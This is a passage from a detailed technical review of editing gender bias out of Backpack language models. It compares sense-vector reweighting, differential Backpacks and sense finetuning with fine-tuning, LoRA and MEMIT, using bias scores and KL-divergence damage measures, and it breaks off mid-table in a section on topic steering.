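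Stronger baselines were available in 2023. Researchers had already traced much of the gender bias in pretrained Transformers to a small share of neurons and attention heads, which are more promising places to intervene than the embedding. SelfDebias (2021) was another option. According to *GRADIEND* (2025), it runs the model with and without a prefix that encourages bias, then lowers the probability of the words that the prefix made more likely. Hewitt and colleagues didn't compare their edit with either approach or with fine-tuning.

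Later work makes it clearer that the 5% result in this test is not the limit for Transformers. Shan and Mueller (2025) edited Gemma-2-9B, a Google Transformer with about 9 billion parameters, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal states into many separate features. Switching off selected features reduced stereotypes about gender and profession without making the model worse at recognising the demographic associations of names. Shan and Mueller used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly with the Backpack's 44% or 65%.

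Applying the 2016 projection to the Backpack's sense vectors would have been a more informative test. Subtracting the part along g from all sixteen sense vectors of "nurse" would make the word's direct contribution to the odds of "he" against "she" exactly zero in every text. Any remaining preference would have to come from other words or from the sense weights. The subtraction would also leave most of each vector in place, including most of what is unrelated to pronouns. Hewitt and colleagues don't report such a test.

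### Different starting points

Before editing, the Backpack was less biased than the Transformer, with a bias score of 4.34 compared with 7.02. Hewitt and colleagues say they have no strong hypothesis about the cause. The unedited Backpack was also less biased than the edited Transformer, which scored 6.72.

Comparing the final scores would therefore overstate the edit's effect. The best Backpack result is 4.56 points below the best result for an edited Transformer, but slightly more than half of that gap, 2.38 points, existed before editing. This initial gap might reflect the architecture, the extra 46 million parameters or chance variation in a single training run. A few texts in which the Transformer is extremely lopsided could also account for much of the difference, because of how the score is averaged.

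Comparing percentages avoids that mistake but still introduces a slight distortion. If an edit lowers the log-odds of the favoured pronoun by 0.5, a ratio of 4.34 falls to 2.63, which removes 51% of the excess over 1. A ratio of 7.02 falls to 4.26, which removes only 46%, so the same edit looks slightly less effective in the more biased text. This distortion is far too small to explain the gap between 5% and 44%, so the Backpack edit did reduce the bias by much more than the embedding edit. It is still uncertain how the Backpack edit would have compared with a good Transformer edit if both had started from equal bias.

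### "They" and other words

The score uses only the probabilities of "he" and "she", so it doesn't measure the slight rise of "they" relative to them. Hewitt and colleagues give no figure for that rise. Many editors would welcome it when a sentence doesn't specify a person's gender, though it was a by-product of the edit.

Other by-products follow from the printed scores. Suppose sense 10 of "developer" has a weight of 0.1 in some text. Removing it raises the logit of "she" by 1.215 and that of "HR" by 1.213, so both become about 3.4 times as likely relative to a token the sense doesn't affect. A different weight would change both increases by the same factor, so the edit raises "HR" almost as much as "she" in any context. This may do little harm where "HR" was very unlikely to come next, because it stays unlikely at 3.4 times its former probability. After "nurse", the edit lowers "professional"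 slightly more than "She", which may matter more because "professional" isn't an unlikely word in a text about a nurse.

Hewitt and colleagues don't report the edited model's perplexity or measure how much the probabilities of other words changed. A low bias score can't replace these measurements, because a model that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would score a perfect 1 and be useless. The edited Backpack is far from that extreme. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the edit's effect by plotting the most likely next words after "when the nurse walked into the room" as they turn sense 10 down from full strength to zero. However, the plot covers only one sentence, and they describe the bias test as a limited setting.

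Later experiments added the missing controls. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues evaluated pronoun edits under a strict cap on the model's overall loss and tested them on hard negatives, texts where the edit should have no effect. Skianis and colleagues measured perplexity and how much the probabilities of non-gendered words shifted.

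## Halving, removing or reversing a gender sense, with the damage measured

In November 2026, Skianis and colleagues halved, removed or reversed the gender sense of 20 profession nouns and measured the remaining bias and how far each edit shifted the model's other predictions. They made the same edits to softmax Backpacks and to their own differential Backpacks.

### How a sense weight becomes negative

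For each sense number, the differential Backpack computes two softmaxes over the positions in the text, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts a multiple of the second:

sense weights = A₁ − λA₂

The model learns a separate λ for each sense number. Wherever λA₂ is larger than A₁, the weight is negative, and the model subtracts that word's sense vector from the sum. *Differential Transformer* (2024) introduced the subtraction of λA₂ from A₁ in the attention layers of ordinary Transformers, intended to cancel noise that the two softmaxes share. In a Backpack, this subtraction changes only the weights, so the prediction is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

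The weights for each sense number sum to 1 − λ, instead of 1 as in the softmax design. In the trained models λ averaged between 0.84 and 0.88, so the positive and negative weights nearly cancelled, and 42 to 45% of the total weight (ignoring signs) was negative. These models depend heavily on subtraction. When Skianis and colleagues removed it from a trained model with 170 million parameters, perplexity rose from 23.2 to 252, but a softmax Backpack trained from the start without subtraction reached 23.8.

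The river sense of "bank" is a clear example of context opposing a sense. Its weight was −0.10 in a text about a river and −0.50 in a financial text, while the weight of the finance sense rose from 0.33 to 0.46. In the softmax model, the finance sense rose from 0.09 to 0.36, but the river sense was already close to zero, the lowest possible weight, and hardly changed.

In the 70-million-parameter model, removing the subtraction lowered the log-probability of the correct next token by 2.24 on average after words with eight or more dictionary meanings, and by 2.45 after words with only one. If negative weights served mainly to rule out the wrong meaning of a word, the drop should have been larger after words with many meanings.

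A softmax Backpack can also imitate subtraction if it has enough senses. Skianis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task in which the correct output was 1.5 times one word's vector minus half of another's. With one sense per word, the softmax model had a squared error of 0.275, while the differential model's error was zero. With sixteen senses per word, both errors were tiny (0.002 and 0.005), because the softmax model could learn senses that cancel one another.

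### Three edits and a measure of bias

The test put 20 profession nouns into six sentence templates. For each noun, Skianis and colleagues chose as the gender sense the one with the largest difference, in either direction, between its projections on "he" and "she":

gender sense of x = the ℓ with the largest | C(x)ₗ·E(he) − C(x)ₗ·E(she) |

This calculation is exact, but it ignores the sense weights. A sense with a very large difference may receive almost no weight in a sentence. Another sense then contributes more to the bias, and the edit does not change that sense.

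They then edited the weight of the gender sense while the model ran, either halving it, removing it by setting it to zero, or reversing it. Reversal, which they call suppression, made the weight negative while keeping its size, so 0.1 became −0.1. In a softmax Backpack, multiplying the stored sense vector by −1 has the same effect as reversal. In a differential Backpack, reversal flips only the positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged, so no fixed change to the vector can reproduce it.

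Reversing a positive weight changes the log-odds of the two pronouns by twice as much as removing it, which can easily be too much. For example, the invented nurse sense adds 1.15 to the log-odds of "she" against "he". If nothing else in the text favours either pronoun, removing the sense gives even odds, while reversing it makes "he" 3.2 times as likely as "she", a bias as large as the original but in the other direction. Reversal leaves less bias than removal only where the rest of the sum favours the same pronoun by more than half as much as the sense does.

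The bias score is the average size of the log-odds, regardless of direction:

bias score = average of | log p(he) − log p(she) |

A model with no preference in any text would score 0. Raising e to the power of the score gives the typical odds, so a score of 1.1 means that one pronoun is about three times as likely as the other. Because the score averages logarithms, a few lopsided texts affect it much less than they affected the 2023 average of ratios. The two scores can't be compared directly, because the 4.34 that Hewitt and colleagues reported for their unedited Backpack corresponds to at most 1.47 on the new scale, and they used different prompts.

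### The measure of damage

To measure damage, Skianis and colleagues left out the gendered words, rescaled the probabilities of all other tokens to sum to one, and calculated the KL divergence between the edited and unedited predictions. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero if nothing has changed. With p for the probabilities before an edit and p* for those after it, the usual form is

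KL = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / p*(w) )

where the sum runs over the tokens w. If two words were equally likely before an edit and have probabilities of 66% and 34% after it, the KL divergence is about 0.056. For a shift to 77% and 23% it is about 0.173.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used KL divergence in this way to test edits of facts, because checking only the old and new answers misses changes in the probability of any other word. Comparing the edited model with the original also requires no answer key. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that an unedited Llama 3, a Transformer from Meta, matched the expected answers to only about a third of the questions in one widely used test of side effects.

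Skianis and colleagues don't name the texts on which they computed the KL divergence. They report it "over 20 profession nouns", in the same table as the bias scores, so they presumably used the same six templates. They are very unlikely to have used general text, because the divergence is exactly zero wherever none of the edited nouns has occurred, and an average over ordinary web pages would be far smaller than most of the figures they report. The figures therefore almost certainly come from predictions made shortly after an edited noun, where damage is most likely.

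### Results at three sizes

Each cell gives the bias score, followed by the KL divergence in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | Halved | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 70M | 1.14 | 1.06 (0.002) | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| Differential, 70M | 1.77 | 1.65 (0.006) | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| Softmax, 170M | 1.74 | 1.42 (0.015) | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| Differential, 170M | 1.92 | 1.62 (0.004) | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
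| Softmax, 350M | 1.29 | 1.08 (0.009) | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| Differential, 350M | 1.49 | 1.29 (0.003) | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

At 170 million parameters, reversal lowered the differential model's bias by 39.7% and the softmax model's by 31.4%. In odds, the differential model fell from 6.8:1 to 3.2:1 and the softmax model from 5.7:1 to 3.3:1. The two ended with almost the same bias, so the differential model's larger percentage reduction reflects its higher starting bias. The damage differed more clearly, with a KL divergence of 0.056 for the differential model and 0.173 for the softmax model.

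Removal allows a cleaner comparison because it lowered the bias equally in both designs. At 170 million parameters, the bias fell by 0.54 in each model, with a KL divergence of 0.015 in the differential model and 0.052 in the softmax model. At 350 million, it fell by 0.33 in each, with divergences of 0.011 and 0.037. The differential model's divergence was about 30% of the softmax model's at both sizes. The ability to reverse a sense can't explain this advantage, since removal doesn't require negative weights.

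Skianis and colleagues compare the designs by how much bias an edit removes for a given amount of damage, and by that standard the differential Backpack is better at both larger sizes. But it also starts with more bias, which roughly cancels out its lower damage, so its advantage mostly disappears if an editor cares more about how much bias is left. At 170 million parameters, removing the sense from the softmax model left a bias of 1.20 at a divergence of 0.052, and reversing it in the differential model left 1.16 at 0.056. At 350 million, the same two edits left 0.96 at 0.037 and 1.01 at 0.042, so the softmax model was slightly better on both counts.

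### Why reversal did little for the softmax model

In the softmax model with 170 million parameters, reversing the gender sense instead of removing it lowered the bias only from 1.20 to 1.19 and more than tripled the KL divergence. In the differential model, the same change lowered the bias from 1.38 to 1.16. Skianis and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that only a model trained with negative weights can make use of them.

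Overshooting explains at least part of the softmax result. In a softmax Backpack, the log-odds change in exact proportion to the edit. Halving the sense lowered the bias score by 0.32, so without overshooting, removal would have lowered it by 0.64 and reversal by 1.28. The actual falls were 0.54 and 0.55. They can only be smaller if the preference in some texts passed through zero and grew in the other direction. Reversal must therefore have left the model favouring the formerly less likely pronoun in some texts, and much of the edit's effect went into creating this opposite bias.

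A gentler reversal, such as multiplying the weight by −0.5, might have worked better. Skianis and colleagues don't report that edit, and the published results are compatible with a score anywhere from about 0.98 to 1.20 for it in the softmax model. It would also have done less damage than a full reversal. At this model size, each doubling of the edit (from halving to removal, and from removal to reversal) multiplied the KL divergence by three to four in both designs. A larger edit therefore does disproportionately more damage, even when it doesn't overshoot.

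### The opposite ordering at 70 million parameters

At the smallest size, the softmax Backpack did better. Reversal lowered the bias by about 0.3 in both designs, but the KL divergence was 0.030 in the softmax model and 0.095 in the differential one. The softmax model also ended with much less bias, at odds of 2.4 to 1 against 4.3 to 1. Skianis and colleagues have no explanation for this and claim an advantage for their design only at 170 million parameters and above.

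The change may come from the training data rather than model size. The 70-million-parameter models were trained on about 1.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia articles, and the larger ones on 13.1 billion tokens of web text. The amount or the type of text could affect how the models store gender, and nobody has tested a small model trained on the web text or a large one trained on Wikipedia.

The difference between the designs could also be due to chance, because the gender results come from one training run of each design at each size. Skianis and colleagues trained three runs of each design at the two smaller sizes to compare perplexity, but they report gender edits for only one run of each. The unedited scores suggest that chance may matter a good deal. The softmax model's starting bias was 1.74 at 170 million parameters and 1.29 at 350 million, even though both models trained on the same text.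 That gap is more than twice as large as the gap between the two designs at either size. The differential Backpack's lower damage at both larger sizes is encouraging, but its damage was higher at the smallest size, and a few repeated runs could still overturn the result.

The results also don't show that negative weights are the cause. Skianis and colleagues trained control models to compare perplexity, some of which added the second softmax instead of subtracting it, while others rescaled a single softmax. They report no gender edits on these controls.

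### Whether the edits are surgical

Skianis and colleagues call all of their edits "surgical" because perplexity on held-out text changed by less than 0.004. But an edit to 20 nouns can hardly change an average over general text, however much it affects the sentences that contain those nouns.

By a rough calculation, a tiny rise in perplexity can accompany serious harm to a few predictions. At a perplexity of 23, a rise of 0.004 corresponds to an average fall of about 0.00017 in the log-probability of the correct token. If the edit mattered for only one prediction in 5,000, a frequency invented for illustration, the same rise could mean a fall of about 0.86 at each of those places, which would cut the probability of the correct token by more than half. Gains and losses also cancel in the average, because the same edit worsens predictions about nurses who are women and improves predictions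 about nurses who are men.

The KL figures confirm that the perplexity test is insensitive. All these edits passed it, yet their KL divergences range from 0.002 for the mildest to 0.233 for the most damaging, more than a hundredfold difference. A divergence of 0.233 is larger than the one produced by changing an even choice between two words to 77% against 23%. "Surgical" describes the halved senses fairly well, but it overstates the precision of the most damaging edit.

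Edits of facts in Transformers have shown the same weakness in testing. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model would then also complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The standard test of side effects missed such errors because its prompts didn't mention the edited subject. They repeated the test with the edited statement in front of each prompt, using GPT-J models edited with ROME, a method that changes one layer of a Transformer. The edited models still preferred the right answer to the newly inserted one for 79% of related facts on the standard prompts, but for only 33% on the extended ones. The unedited model did so for 83% and 63%, so the added statement explains some of the drop and the edit much of it.

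Hewitt and colleagues found similar evidence in their 2024 experiments on Backpacks. They let an edit multiply the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on general text by at most 1.001, 1.0001 or 1.00001. Some of their trained sense edits stayed within the 1.0001 limit but still made the Backpack worse on hard negatives, which are texts an edit should not affect. This damage fell close to zero only under the strictest limit. A perplexity change of 0.004 in the 2026 models corresponds to multiplying the loss by between 1.00005 and 1.00007, which is more than the strictest limit allows.

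In texts that contain the edited nouns, KL divergence is better evidence than perplexity, but it leaves out the gendered words, so it can't detect when an edit makes a correct pronoun less likely. In the earlier example of the nurse with "her steady hands", removing the nurse sense lowered the odds of the correct "she" from 63:1 to 20:1, and reversing it would lower them to 6.4:1. Skianis and colleagues report no test on texts that already state a person's gender.

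## Learning the gender edit from examples, compared with fine-tuning

The edits described so far multiply one sense of a profession word by a number. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the multiplication with sense finetuning, a short training run that changes several senses of a word at once and can move each in any direction. They compared it with more general ways of editing a language model, limiting how much each edit could worsen the model's overall predictions. They also checked the edited models on texts that already state a person's gender.

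### How an example becomes an edit

The training material for pronouns is tiny. It consists of 20 unfinished sentences, one per profession, such as "The nurse said". Hewitt and colleagues call them canonical examples, because each is a simple instance of the behaviour they want to change. Each sentence comes with two possible next words, "he" and "she", and a loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce:

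loss = | log p(she) − log p(he) |

The loss is zero when the two pronouns are equally likely. It depends only on the balance between them, so an edit could make both much less likely than "they" without increasing the loss. Its average over test sentences is the bias score that Skianis and colleagues used in 2026.

The method first chooses which sense vectors to train. For each example, it gives every sense vector c a score:

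importance of c = (weight of c in predicting "he") + (weight of c in predicting "she") − λ · (average total weight of c in a general text)

"He" and "she" follow the same words here, so the first two terms are equal. The third term penalises senses that the model uses often. Its multiplier, λ, was 1,000 for the gender edits. The first two terms add up to at most 2, so a sense whose total weight averages more than 0.002 per general text gets a negative score, however heavily the example relies on it. This should lower the scores of senses of common words like "the" and "said", leaving mostly senses of the profession word at the top. The method keeps the eight highest-scoring senses for each example, so the whole gender edit changes at most 160 of the Backpack's 804,112 sense vectors.

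The score does not measure what a sense contributes to the pronouns, so sense finetuning can select a heavily weighted sense that has nothing to do with gender. Skianis and colleagues instead chose senses by their projections on "he" and "she" and ignored their weights.

Training then changes the selected vectors, and because the Backpack's logits are a weighted sum, the direction of the change is easy to derive. If the model leans towards "she" in the example, the loss falls fastest when c moves along

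−α · (E(she) − E(he))

where α is the weight of c in the example, and E(she) and E(he) are the two pronouns' columns of the embedding matrix. If the model leans towards "he", the sign flips. Take a step of size η along this line, and in any other text, where c has weight α′, the log-odds of "she" against "he" fall by

η · α · α′ · |E(she) − E(he)|²

The edit moves every selected sense along the same line, whether or not that sense favoured a pronoun before. It can therefore leave much of the original gender sense in place and cancel it with other senses of the same word.

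The line is also the gender direction of the 2016 word-embedding method, which had little effect when Hewitt and colleagues applied it to a Transformer's input embeddings in 2023. Here it changes vectors that go directly into the final sum. The path isn't perfectly straight, because the optimiser rescales each of a vector's 768 numbers separately and Hewitt and colleagues add a KL-divergence penalty for changing the model's predictions on general web text. For an edit with one right answer, such as the capital of a country, the step instead moves the sense towards the answer's column of E and away from the average column of the words the model currently predicts.

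### The other methods

Full fine-tuning trains all of a model's parameters on the examples. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to some of the model's matrices, each the product of two thin matrices. MEMIT was built to edit facts in Transformers. It finds an internal state at the end of a marked phrase that would produce the wanted prediction, then adjusts several feed-forward layers to produce roughly that state.

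Full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same 20 examples, the same loss and the same kind of penalty as sense finetuning. For each method on the Backpack, Hewitt and colleagues tried 25 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and penalty strength, and kept the best.

LoRA was at a disadvantage on the Backpack, though, because Hewitt and colleagues applied it only to the Transformer's feed-forward matrices. The Transformer in a Backpack computes only the sense weights, so LoRA had to balance the pronouns by reweighting the existing sense vectors without changing them. Hewitt and colleagues don't report applying LoRA to the network that generates the sense vectors, which might have worked better.

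### Results on the Backpack

The test used 360 texts about the same 20 professions, such as "I went over to talk to the nurse;". They are less uniform than the training sentences and longer, averaging about 11 tokens instead of 4. A text counts as a success if neither pronoun is more than 1.5 times as likely as the other, which means the favoured pronoun has at most 60% of their combined probability. Hewitt and colleagues chose the settings using a separate set of examples and texts.

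They also limited how much an edit could raise the model's average loss on general web text, testing limits of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%, and stopped training at the last pass through the examples that stayed within the limit. For a Backpack with a perplexity of 20.1, these limits allow perplexity to rise by about 0.06, 0.006 and 0.0006.

Before editing, the Backpack succeeded on 9.2% of the texts. The table gives the change in percentage points.

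| Allowed rise in general loss | Sense finetuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +13.9 | +5.2 | −0.9 |
| 0.01% | +11.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.001% | +12.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

These are averages over ten runs. The standard errors are 1.1 or 1.2 points for sense finetuning and below 1 for the other two, so sense finetuning's lead isn't an accident of the random seed. (Ten seeds say nothing about how the results would vary with a different set of professions.)

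The best of these edits raises the share of texts that pass by 13.9 points, from 9.2% to 23.1%, so nearly four in five still fail. One reason is that training balances the pronouns in a single sentence about a nurse, and a fixed change to a word, learned or not, can't also balance them in every other sentence.

The pass mark is also strict. An edit that lowers a text's ratio from 20:1 to 2:1 removes most of the bias, but the text still fails. The success rates therefore don't measure how much bias is left on average. They also don't show whether learning the edit works better than removing sense 10 by hand, because Hewitt and colleagues don't report results for the hand-made edit on this test.

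LoRA's poor results are partly due to an imperfect search for settings. Any edited model that meets the 0.01% limit also meets the 0.1% limit, so with a perfect search the looser limit could never give a worse result. Yet LoRA lost 0.9 points at 0.1% and only 0.1 at 0.01%. Hewitt and colleagues found every method very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and 25 random tries may not have been enough. The full fine-tuning results at the stricter limits are simpler to explain, because the best learning rate there was about 40 times smaller than at the loosest limit, and training at such a low rate hardly changes the model.

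### Whether the limits are equally hard to meet

The same cap on general loss constrains the two methods very differently. Sense finetuning can raise that loss only where an edited word has appeared, while full fine-tuning can raise it in any text.

In the earlier invented case, an edit matters for one prediction in 5,000. A 0.1% rise in a loss of 3 averages 0.003 per token. If all of it fell on those predictions, the log-probability of each could drop by 15, so the 0.1% limit would not really constrain the damage. The 0.01% limit would allow a drop of 1.5 at each, and only the 0.001% limit, which would allow 0.15, would keep the damage near a profession word small.

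The results are consistent with this. Hewitt and colleagues' search chose the same settings for sense finetuning at all three limits, and the gain from sense finetuning hardly changed between the two stricter ones, while full fine-tuning lost all its gain once the limit tightened. This is an advantage for an editor who wants ordinary text to stay as it was. But it comes from where the edit acts, and we can infer little from it about what happens in the sentences that mention nurses.

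Even the 0.1% limit is fairly strict. When Skianis and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter softmax Backpack three times, the standard deviation of its perplexity was 0.13, about twice the increase that limit allows. Hewitt and colleagues consider the stricter limits arguably the most important, because the aim is to change the model as little as possible. Someone willing to accept a perplexity increase smaller than the difference between two training runs might reasonably look at the first row of each table instead.

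### Adding the Backpack's changes to GPT-J

The choice of limit decides the comparison on GPT-J. Because GPT-J has no sense vectors to train, Hewitt and colleagues added the difference between the edited and the original Backpack to its predictions:

new log p = GPT-J's log p + β · (edited Backpack's log p − original Backpack's log p)

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. They set the multiplier β as close to 1 as the loss limit allowed. The two models have to share a vocabulary of tokens, which is why they used GPT-J.

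GPT-J succeeded on 13.6% of the texts before editing. The gains, again in percentage points, were:

| Allowed rise in general loss | Backpack's changes added | Full fine-tuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +6.1 | +22.1 | +5.6 |
| 0.01% | +5.0 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| 0.001% | +4.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

At the loosest limit, ordinary fine-tuning of the large Transformer does much better than the borrowed edit. It brings GPT-J to a 35.7% success rate, the highest in either table and well above anything sense finetuning reached on the Backpack itself. At the two stricter limits, the borrowed edit does better. Its margin at 0.01% is between two and three standard errors, which is fairly clear but not overwhelming. At 0.001%, it still works, while the two fine-tuning methods achieve almost nothing.

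The borrowed edit gains less on GPT-J than on the Backpack, probably because training fitted it to the Backpack's bias rather than GPT-J's. Suppose the Backpack favours "she" by 4 to 1 in some text and the edit makes the odds even. With β at 1, adding the same change to GPT-J divides its odds by 4. If GPT-J's odds were 10 to 1 for "she", they would fall to 2.5 to 1, and if they were 2 to 1, they would become 2 to 1 for "he". Hewitt and colleagues don't test this explanation, but an edit of this kind can be expected to remove only the bias that the two models share.

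### MEMIT and the value of marking the right word

The strongest result for an ordinary Transformer comes from Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The 2024 experiments tested six kinds of edit, including pronouns and facts about capitals and chief executives. Averaged over all six, LoRA did best on Pythia and full fine-tuning did worst. For pronouns, however, MEMIT's result on the largest model depended almost entirely on one detail of the input.

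MEMIT needs someone to mark a phrase in each example and attaches the edit to the last token of that phrase. At first, Hewitt and colleagues gave it no more help than the other methods had, so they marked all of "The nurse said". This attached the edit to "said", a word that a test sentence about a nurse may not contain. This version gained 7.3 points on Pythia 6.9B at the 0.01% limit. When they marked only "nurse", the gain was 32.2 points.

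Hewitt and colleagues call the second version an oracle setting, because it uses information that the other methods lack, and they say the gender result surprised them. The extra information is easy to supply for this task, since anyone who wants to remove the bias attached to 20 job titles can list those titles. Sense finetuning finds them by itself, through the weights, which is a practical advantage, but the 32.2-point gain is well over twice what sense finetuning achieved on the Backpack at the same limit. The two gains come from different models with different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that an effective pronoun edit under a tight loss limit doesn't require sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues report no MEMIT results for GPT-J or the Backpack, which would have made the comparison much cleaner.

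Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters did very well on the pronoun test before editing, which Hewitt and colleagues take as a sign that these models hadn't learned the stereotypes yet. Small size can't be the whole explanation, since the Backpack has only 170 million parameters and passed 9.2% of the time.

A later experiment seems at first to contradict the MEMIT result. In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied MEMIT and three other editing methods to Llama 3.2 3B, a Transformer from Meta, and made its gender bias far worse. They measured the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she", which can range from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.26 before editing and between 0.90 and 0.98 afterwards. After "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave "she" a probability of 53% and "he" 2%, while one of the edited models gave "she" 0% and "he" 100%.

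The difference comes from the goal of the edit. Qin and colleagues explain that the editing methods turned the model into an "anti-bias" one, replacing each stereotype with its opposite. Hewitt and colleagues had rewritten MEMIT's objective so that it stopped at equal probabilities. A method that can change a prediction by a large amount needs an objective that keeps it from overshooting. The absolute log-ratio provides one because it is smallest when the probabilities are equal.

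### Texts that have already given a pronoun

Hewitt and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write the hard negatives for gender, which are texts where the edit should not change the model's predictions. Each text mentions one of the edited professions, refers to the person with a pronoun, and stops where a matching pronoun should follow. They measured the change in the matching pronoun's negative log-probability after the edit, and an increase means that the edit damaged the model's prediction.

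On the Backpack, the change in this gender test was 0.0 for all three methods at all three limits. Sense finetuning did overreach in other tasks on the Backpack. Averaged over all six kinds of edit, its damage on hard negatives was 2.2 at the loosest limit, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.0 at the strictest, while full fine-tuning and LoRA stayed between −0.1 and 0.3. Nearly all of sense finetuning's damage came from two tasks. One made stereotypes about groups less likely (for example, that researchers are coldhearted) and then tested whether the model could still predict a definition of the group. The other taught correct endings for rare verbs.

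The loss functions may explain why the stereotype and verb tasks suffered and the pronoun task didn't. The pronoun loss can't go below zero, so training can't reduce it further once the two words are balanced. The stereotype loss is the log-probability of the unwanted word, which training can keep lowering without limit, and the verb loss has no lower bound either. These two tasks also had far more training examples, 1,053 and 240 against 20 for pronouns, and so more sense vectors to disturb, but nobody has tested the two explanations separately.

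The gender result of 0.0 is reassuring but coarse, because rounding to one decimal place can hide a fall of up to about 5% in the probability of the correct pronoun. A loss in texts about nurses who are women can also cancel a gain in texts about nurses who are men. In the earlier invented example of a nurse whose pronoun the text has already given, the loss is about 0.03 and the gain about 0.10, so a test with equal numbers of both texts would show a slight improvement. Hewitt and colleagues measured accuracy rather than any change from the original model because they considered an improvement welcome even if the edit was not meant to produce it.

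Transformers did somewhat worse. On Pythia, at the loosest limit, both LoRA and full fine-tuning noticeably weakened the model's ability to repeat the correct pronoun. MEMIT did not, and it almost always raised the model's score slightly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that MEMIT may simply make texts resembling its examples more likely in general, which this measure would count as an improvement.

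On GPT-J, at the loosest limit, full fine-tuning raised the negative log-probability of the correct pronoun by 0.04, from 1.60, and LoRA raised it by 0.03. Adding the Backpack's changes left it the same to two decimal places at every limit. The rise from full fine-tuning lowers the typical probability of the correct pronoun from about 20.2% to 19.4%. That is a small loss for a gain of 22.1 points on the main test, unless it is concentrated in a few texts where the model now gets the person's gender wrong.

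The trained Transformers probably overcorrect because all 20 examples reward equal odds for "he" and "she". A method that can change the whole network can learn to even out those two words regardless of the preceding text. Sense finetuning has less scope to do this because it does not change the sense weights.

Qin and colleagues built a similar test with 786 texts containing hints such as "his" or "her". They describe it as the first for debiasing, apparently unaware of the earlier one. Their score is the average probability of the right pronoun minus that of the wrong one. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.50 before editing and 0.00 after each of the four editing methods, as would happen if the edited models gave the same pronoun whatever the hint. Damage this large is easy to detect, but the published averages can't show whether sense finetuning causes small shifts in particular texts.

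### Replication and newer baselines

No independent group seems to have repeated the pronoun experiment. An earlier version of the work, *Teaching language models with canonical examples*, reports the same approach with the same 170-million-parameter Backpack and GPT-J, so it isn't separate evidence. Skianis and colleagues cite sense finetuning, but they edit gender only by rescaling or reversing weights with a fixed rule, and they don't include a fine-tuning baseline.

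Their differential Backpack would also need a modified method. The importance score adds up weights, so a sense with a strongly negative weight would rank near the bottom even if it had a large effect on the pronouns. Training on one sentence would cause another problem, because the learned change would have the opposite effect in any text where the sense's weight had the opposite sign.

Meanwhile, fine-tuning has improved as a baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) traces the method's poor reputation in model editing to flawed implementations. With these corrected and the training restricted to a well-chosen part of the network, fine-tuning outperformed the leading editing methods, handled 100,000 edits and worked on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues apply a similar idea to gender. They rank a Transformer's blocks by how much each one changes the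 internal state on sentences about professions, then fine-tune only the top-ranked block, and they report less gender bias with general abilities intact. (Their ranking measures how much a block changes the state in any respect, so it isn't specific to gender.)

Hewitt and colleagues tried neither kind of localised fine-tuning. Their full fine-tuning updated every parameter, and they chose the range of layers for LoRA at random. A better-placed update might keep more of GPT-J's 22.1-point gain under a tighter loss limit, and comparing sense finetuning with such an update would be a much harder test than the 2024 baselines were.

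However, even well-implemented fine-tuning can increase bias. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on five models that answer questions about images. Full fine-tuning generally removed more gender bias but also reduced performance more. Both methods increased the bias in one model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, and full fine-tuning increased it more.

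## Steering text towards a topic by reweighting senses

Each gender edit affects only a few sense vectors. In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues also used sense vectors to make the Backpack write about a chosen topic, such as sports or music. Their method scales up two in five of the model's sense vectors during text generation. At moderate strength, the method produced on-topic text about as often as an established method for Transformers, and its text was closer to human writing.

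### Scoring every sense against a word list

The user describes a topic with one to three words. For sports the list is just "sports", for arts and culture it is "arts" and "culture", and the longest lists have three words, such as "news", "social" and "concern". The method then gives every sense vector in the vocabulary a score:

score of a sense = (sum of its projections on the topic words) / (its largest projection on any token)

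Dividing a sense's projection on the topic word by its largest projection on any token changes how the senses rank. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sense has a projection of 6 on "sports" and a largest projection of 12, which gives it a score of 0.5. Another has a projection of 2.4 on "sports" and a largest projection of 3, for a score of 0.8. The second sense ranks higher, although at the same sense weight it adds less than half as much to the logit of "sports". The score therefore measures how strongly a sense promotes the topic relative to the token it promotes most.

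Hewitt and colleagues describe the divisor in words as the largest absolute projection, but their formulas use the largest positive one. The two differ when a sense's strongest projection is negative. For example, if a sense has a projection of 2.5 on "sports", and its projections on all tokens range from −15 to 5, it scores 0.5 by the formulas and 0.17 by the description.

Finding the largest projection of every sense takes about 40 billion dot products, one for each pairing of the 804,112 sense vectors with the 50,257 tokens. These projections don't depend on the topic, so they can be computed once and reused.

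### The multipliers and how far they reach

The method ranks all the senses by score and cuts the ranking at three quantiles, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. (The 0.95 quantile is the score that 95% of the senses fall below.) Each of the four resulting groups gets its own multiplier, δ, which depends on how strongly the user wants to steer:

| Group | Senses in it | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
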